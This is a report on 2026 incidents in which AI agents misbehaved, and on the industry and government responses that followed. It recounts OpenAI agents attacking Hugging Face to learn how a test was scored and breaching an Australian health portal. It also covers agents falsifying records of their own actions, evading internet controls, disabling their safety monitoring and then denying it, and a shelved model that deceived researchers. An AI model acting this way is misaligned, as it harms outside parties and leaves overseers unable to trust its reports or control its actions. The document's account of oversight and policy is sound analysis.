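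Errors in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for another way to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even when they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR checked of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone using such records to investigate an incident.

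OpenAI chose the period METR could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It had too many records to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It did not examine how OpenAI had run its own investigation or what the company planned to fix.

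METR also admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. California's DMV did not have this problem with Cruise, because it could suspend the company's permits whether or not Cruise cooperated.

### What the companies disclosed later

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed an evaluation's settings, according to a company account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Most therefore happened before the attack, and the public learned of them months later. Information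 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June and the government did not find out until September.

The problem continued after the summer. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so.

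Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Amodei described Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents, but that doesn't prove its agents behave worst, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more to report.

### From the employees' letter to the shelved model

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack on Hugging Face began |
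|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish a letter about slowing AI development | 17 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 46 |
| 8 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning | 59 |
| 11 September | Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI share listing in 2026 | 62 |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower development | 63 |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | 79 |
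| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started work with employee-like access | 96 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of AI research at Anthropic | 117 |

The letter, titled "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A day later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures. The passage quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) is about companies coming close to automating AI research, so the letter was probably not just a reaction to the break-in.

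The letter also put mild pressure on the companies, because its request was to Washington and a company could support it without changing anything. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

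The researcher's resignation was more hostile. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of acting irresponsibly in building ever more capable systems. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

In the interview that Ma describes, Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to sell shares to the public. He added that OpenAI needed the freedom to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interests. This is a sensible reason to stay private, but it may not be the main one. In June, before the break-in, the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. SpaceX's shares had just fallen sharply after its listing, and markets were unstable. The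 safety concerns may have settled a decision that OpenAI had nearly made already.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his personal judgment. If he is right, most of the loss would fall on people who had no dealings with the company responsible.

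His proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

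Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. For the third, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

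Companies could continue training models under this plan, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries him. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now, because researchers can study deception and cheating in real models. The argument depends on safety researchers using the time well, as they do in Gan's model of the race.

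Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI too, also responded favourably. Neither man committed to a particular limit on speed in these replies.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a company released a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it evaluates AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6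 Sol on 26 June. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started the July test with agents running on that model and others, including an unreleased one.

Thirty-three days after promising access, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

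Two documents that METR published on 5 November show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have made that judgment from published information, and METR could publish it even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

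The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make a race between developers worse. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR said that much of what was removed could support more than one conclusion.

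Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain the company at all. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, although Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sit inside some banks. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and similar ties might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

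METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, and METR may also tell readers when a company has removed something important. It also has money from other sources, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can only publish its concerns, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors were backed by a regulator that could shut a plant.

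Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, has a different conflict of interest. The consulting firm helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

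### How much of the plan existed by December

Anthropic had started the first step by December, but the industry as a whole had not completed it. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. The test was useful, but it was not the ongoing access Altman had promised to match. As of 5 November, METR had published nothing about OpenAI comparable to its November assessment of Anthropic.

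Some of this access would probably have come without the break-in. Months before July, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A METR employee had also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems and published the results in March. The summer's events more plausibly explain why Anthropic moved from occasional visits to a permanent team.

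The companies had made less progress on the second step. Altman suggested in September that they might soon agree on a pact to slow development, but the White House accord that followed set no speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise its steps over time. Until it does, the company can change them as easily as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

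### Whether AI development slowed

The companies continued to release more capable models after Amodei's essay.

| Date in 2026 | Release or decision |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI abandons GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, takes first place in an independent ranking |
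| 9 November | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The new models were also much better at some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, completed about 21%. Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so the gap overstates Anthropic's progress over those two months, but it still makes a marked slowdown unlikely.

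OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made it more valuable to customers but more dangerous if it ignored their instructions.

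OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that statement, but outsiders can't tell how much time the requirements have added overall because they don't know OpenAI's original schedule for its other models.

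Release dates are an imperfect measure of pacing. The companies had probably started training most of the autumn's models before Amodei's essay, so a policy change in September might not affect releases until 2027. A moderate slowdown would also be hard to notice, since in Gan's model halving the share of computing power spent on capability research delays a company by only four months. Delayed releases would not prove that research had slowed either, because a company can hold back a model from customers and still use it to develop the next one. Evidence from inside the companies would be more useful, but METR could not publish this kind of information about Anthropic.

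### Why the companies acted

The companies were already discussing a slowdown before the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in early June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. Amodei names the attack as one of the two things that convinced him to go further.

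Public alarm may have affected the timing. But in Navigator's polls, AI rose fastest among people's priorities in September and October, after the companies had started making promises. The warnings from Amodei and Altman may have caused some of that rise.

Pressure from employees fits the dates better. Amodei published his essay four days after the researcher resigned, though he had probably been working on a plan of that size for longer. Both companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This could help explain why Altman promised to match the evaluators within days.

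Legal exposure is harder to assess. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, after the company had already postponed its listing and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen lawsuits much earlier, and another incident involving a model that had already failed internal tests would have been hard to defend in court.

The model's test results best explain why OpenAI abandoned it. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised that behaviour problems could block a release, and this time they did. The break-in may still have contributed by leading OpenAI to raise the bar, which would fit its later statement about stricter requirements.

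OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses would not want an agent that deceives its users or opens applications without permission, and OpenAI already had three new models on sale. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product when its own customers could suffer. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that served customers well and endangered only other people.

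### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on speed could protect its lead by giving rivals less chance to catch up.

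Amodei's proposals seem to go further than self-interest requires. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that following the law should not protect companies from being sued. A company that wanted only to protect its position would more likely ask for a single weak national standard. Anthropic might still gain from strict rules, since it has already paid for evaluators that its competitors would have to find.

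Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposed law but criticizes Amodei's argument about a "race to the top". Amodei says that Anthropic leads this race, in which other companies copy its safety practices, and that it works best when Anthropic has the most advanced models. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, so the benefit of encouraging rivals to copy them is too small to justify speeding up the field. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example, though he thinks it would have less influence.

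Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. There was an example of each in the autumn. Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome judgment about its warning threshold ten days after filing its prospectus, when investors were deciding whether to buy its shares. But it also went ahead with the share sale. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) had noted in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that Altman's postponement put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for slower development the same day. Anthropic published its prospectus 44 days later, and it will need much of the money it raised for the computing power that makes its models more capable.

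Amodei argues that Anthropic cannot make AI safe by stopping development on its own, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Race models also suggest that one company's restraint achieves little. But this defence is convincing only if Anthropic pushes for a rule that would bind its rivals and accepts one that costs it money. That depends on how Anthropic acts when Congress writes the details.

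## The 2026 AI agent break-ins: what governments did

On 12 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers. The controls were the government's most forceful action on AI that year. After the break-ins, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. California sued OpenAI, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Australia began planning tougher rules. By 4 December, none of these later responses had led to a fine or a new law.

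### The order of 2 June

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone. It saw AI development as a race with China and thought this approach would best help the United States win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and officials began to reconsider.

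Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS reports that he told journalists he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had asked companies to give the government 90 days to review a model. The version he signed on 2 June asked for 30, IAPP reports.

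The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials select together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

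Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a licence by himself. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains that he would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the order cites neither. The article also notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners can have a model before the public gets it. The largest companies could benefit from that vagueness, since they are helping to write the rules and are the most likely to become trusted partners.

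### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

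Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to stop customers from using its hacking abilities. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around those safeguards. According to RANE (2026), the information reportedly came from Amazon, and the White House worried that China could get access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one instance, and that people could get similar results from models the government had not restricted, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Still, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

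The controls lasted 18 days. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted them.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Sacks had accused the company of scaremongering to win favourable rules. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Two weeks later the administration restricted OpenAI too, which supports the second explanation, although it used a request for OpenAI and a legal order for Anthropic.

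Officials acted on a private warning because they cared about foreign access and already had a law they could use. No hospital had lost its records to Mythos, and no public campaign had asked for the model's withdrawal. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, points out that officials had to use export law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety. Export law was a poor fit because a rule meant to keep the model from foreigners also took it away from every American customer.

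### Licensing without a law

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration had agreed to a broad release by 8 July.

Think tanks on the left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order an involuntary approval system for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly ignore a request after what had happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but warns that a president with this much discretion could secretly favour one company over another. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions on a model that are publicly explained and can be challenged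 in court.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticizes case-by-case decisions made without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, he believes officials had dismissed the risks, so they had not hired the experts they needed by the time they decided to act.

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

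Based on public information, this system would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The order deals with what outsiders might do with a model after its release, but the agents were running inside OpenAI. Some of them used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that officials had just reviewed. News that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release came on 8 July, the day the agents' messages in METR's records begin.

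### Trump rejects a slowdown

Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September. Trump responded the next day in Ireland, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails but named none, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax".

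Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures. But he said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He preferred to let the companies take the lead.

Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He is right that any company can delay its own model, as OpenAI did two weeks later with GPT-6.1 Astra, but only a common rule would slow its rivals as well.

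Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is reasonable, but limits on every company would be far less likely to bankrupt any one of them than limits on that company alone. Sacks suspected that the leaders wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. A badly written law could do that, since a company with a large compliance department handles paperwork more easily.

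### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company training frontier models should have:

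1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
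4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise problems under competition law. For now, the text contains no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits, though it allows that turning the measures into law later "may make sense". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the text "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

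The accord's supporters have a reasonable case. It took less than three weeks, while the EU AI Act took more than three years to win final approval. Companies that disagree about the danger accepted outside audits and board oversight. They include Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed AI risks as overblown. Huang argued at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also stressed public confidence. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Congress could also learn from a year of audits before deciding what to require, which would make it less likely to write rules that soon become useless.

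Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the accord's practices. OpenAI had internal controls before July, but its agents got around one meant to keep them off the internet. The meeting and its timing were very probably a response to the break-ins and Amodei's essay, since White House officials and Johnson began talking about meetings the day after Amodei published it. The public pressure led the companies to make a joint promise, though many of the practices in it would have existed anyway.

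The board committee could be the most useful part of the accord. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside OpenAI months before the first break-ins. The executives would have found those warnings harder to ignore if independent directors had received them directly. But the accord gives outsiders no way to learn whether a committee has done its job.

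In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. For example, a company could ask its auditor to examine only its chatbot and leave out the agents it uses for research. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, the accord requires an outside auditor. But companies have little to fear if they fall short, because threats from a president who calls the danger a hoax are not convincing.

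California's SB 53 could give some of these promises legal force, because the state can seek penalties from a company that writes the four layers into its published safety framework and then ignores them. A company can avoid those penalties by leaving the layers out of its framework.

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

### Audits without a limit on speed

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race between AI companies. It leaves each company free to choose how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable, so each has the same reasons to hurry as before.

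Audits could still make development safer, for example by showing researchers which precautions work. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their original speed. But because the danger would be lower, the companies would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 66%. Going faster would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain, and between 26% and 34% of it for larger improvements in safety research.

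This is a reason not to rely on audits alone, but they are still worth having because most of the gain remains. Turning the accord into law would not change the result unless the law also limited speed. Gan thinks a voluntary promise to slow down would not have held, because each company would gain by breaking it.

The figures depend on the same assumptions as the rest of the model, which doesn't estimate how well a particular audit works. The model also covers only a single large catastrophe, leaving out smaller incidents. An auditor who had noticed in early July that hundreds of supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without slowing anyone's research.

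### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | How it differs from the others |
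|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

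All three would replace the improvised system of June with a power that Congress had granted. They differ more in how they would deal with an incident like July's. A company could pass an approval test before release and still lose control of agents in its own laboratory. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem, because its evaluators would already be inside the company. It would also make the developer pay when its agents harm a company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. It is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing a speed limit, which Gan finds missing from the accord.

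Most of its measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's model. If it passed in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

The proposals show some change since the summer. In June, Trahan co-wrote a draft that would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, while her revised FRONTIER Act would leave the stronger ones in place. But writing a bill is an easy way to respond to public alarm, and as of 4 December none of the three proposals had become law.

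### California, the EU and Australia

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and METR published its detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI disclosed the attack between those dates, so the table gives a range of days for responses to that attack. Australia's count of days starts in September, when its government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal.

| Authority | Response | Days after disclosure | Does it bind a company? |
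|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Signs the accord, 29 September | 34 to 80 | No |
| European Commission | Has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October | About 50 to 96 | The questions alone do not make them change their testing |
| California | Sues OpenAI, 16 November | 82 to 128 | Only if a court rules against OpenAI or it settles |
| European Commission | Plans formal investigations, but has not opened them by 4 December | At least 100 | Not yet, but they could lead to orders or fines |
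| Australia | Is planning tougher rules in November | About 30 to 90 | Not yet |

The fastest government response required the least of the companies. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took only 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless cars, but OpenAI needed no permit to run its test, so the state had none to suspend.

California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). OpenAI's disclosures may help the state, because most of the misbehaviour it had reported by mid-October happened before the attack. The report of ignored warnings would also help, if accurate. OpenAI could argue that a few misbehaving agents did not make it foreseeable that about 700 would attack another company together. A court may take years to decide, but the state can use the lawsuit to demand internal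 documents much sooner.

If the EU's AI Act applies, the European Commission has stronger powers over OpenAI than California does. It gained them on 2 August, 22 days after the attack began, because the Act had set that date two years earlier. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

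Whether the AI Act covers the break-ins is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). That reading would let researchers study dangerous behaviour without a regulator's permission, which is a good reason for having an exemption.

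There are at least two possible replies. First, the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-5.6 when it ran the July test, although at least one of the other models was unreleased. Second, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's computers were real, although OpenAI did not intend a real-world test. If the Commission accepted the broad reading, a company could avoid the Act's duties by doing its most dangerous work internally, where its most capable models usually are.

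Australia had the clearest complaint, because the agent had broken into a government system. The breach happened in June, and the government did not learn of it for about three months. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia cannot easily inspect a laboratory in California, so its practical choices are to set conditions for selling AI in Australia, rely on American regulators, or require companies to report such breaches quickly, which would at least address the three-month delay.

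### Law, China and party politics

The government's responses in June and September differed partly because of its legal authority. Export law let officials restrict a model overnight because foreigners might use it. That law was little help after an American company's agents escaped from the company's own test in July. The June order also directed prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

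Lack of authority is only part of the explanation. Trump could have asked Congress for more but chose not to, mainly because of China. He had given the same reason for canceling the May signing, and concern about China reportedly also led to the export controls on Anthropic. Rivalry with China can therefore lead officials to set strict rules on who uses a model, but make them reluctant to limit how fast American companies build the next one.

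The argument is a serious one, because if a speed limit applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could catch up, and they might be less careful. But it is weaker against measures that cause little delay, such as audits with published results or a duty to report break-ins within days. It also depends on China refusing any limit of its own. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

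The break-ins became public during a midterm campaign, which gave Democrats a reason to talk about AI and Trump a reason to treat the warnings as an attack. Barack Obama urged his party to campaign on a plan for AI safety. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, criticised Republicans for letting members go home in late September. The election made it politically riskier to ignore AI, but it also left little time to pass legislation.

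Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so they can hold hearings and bring AI bills to a vote. Trump can still veto the bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.
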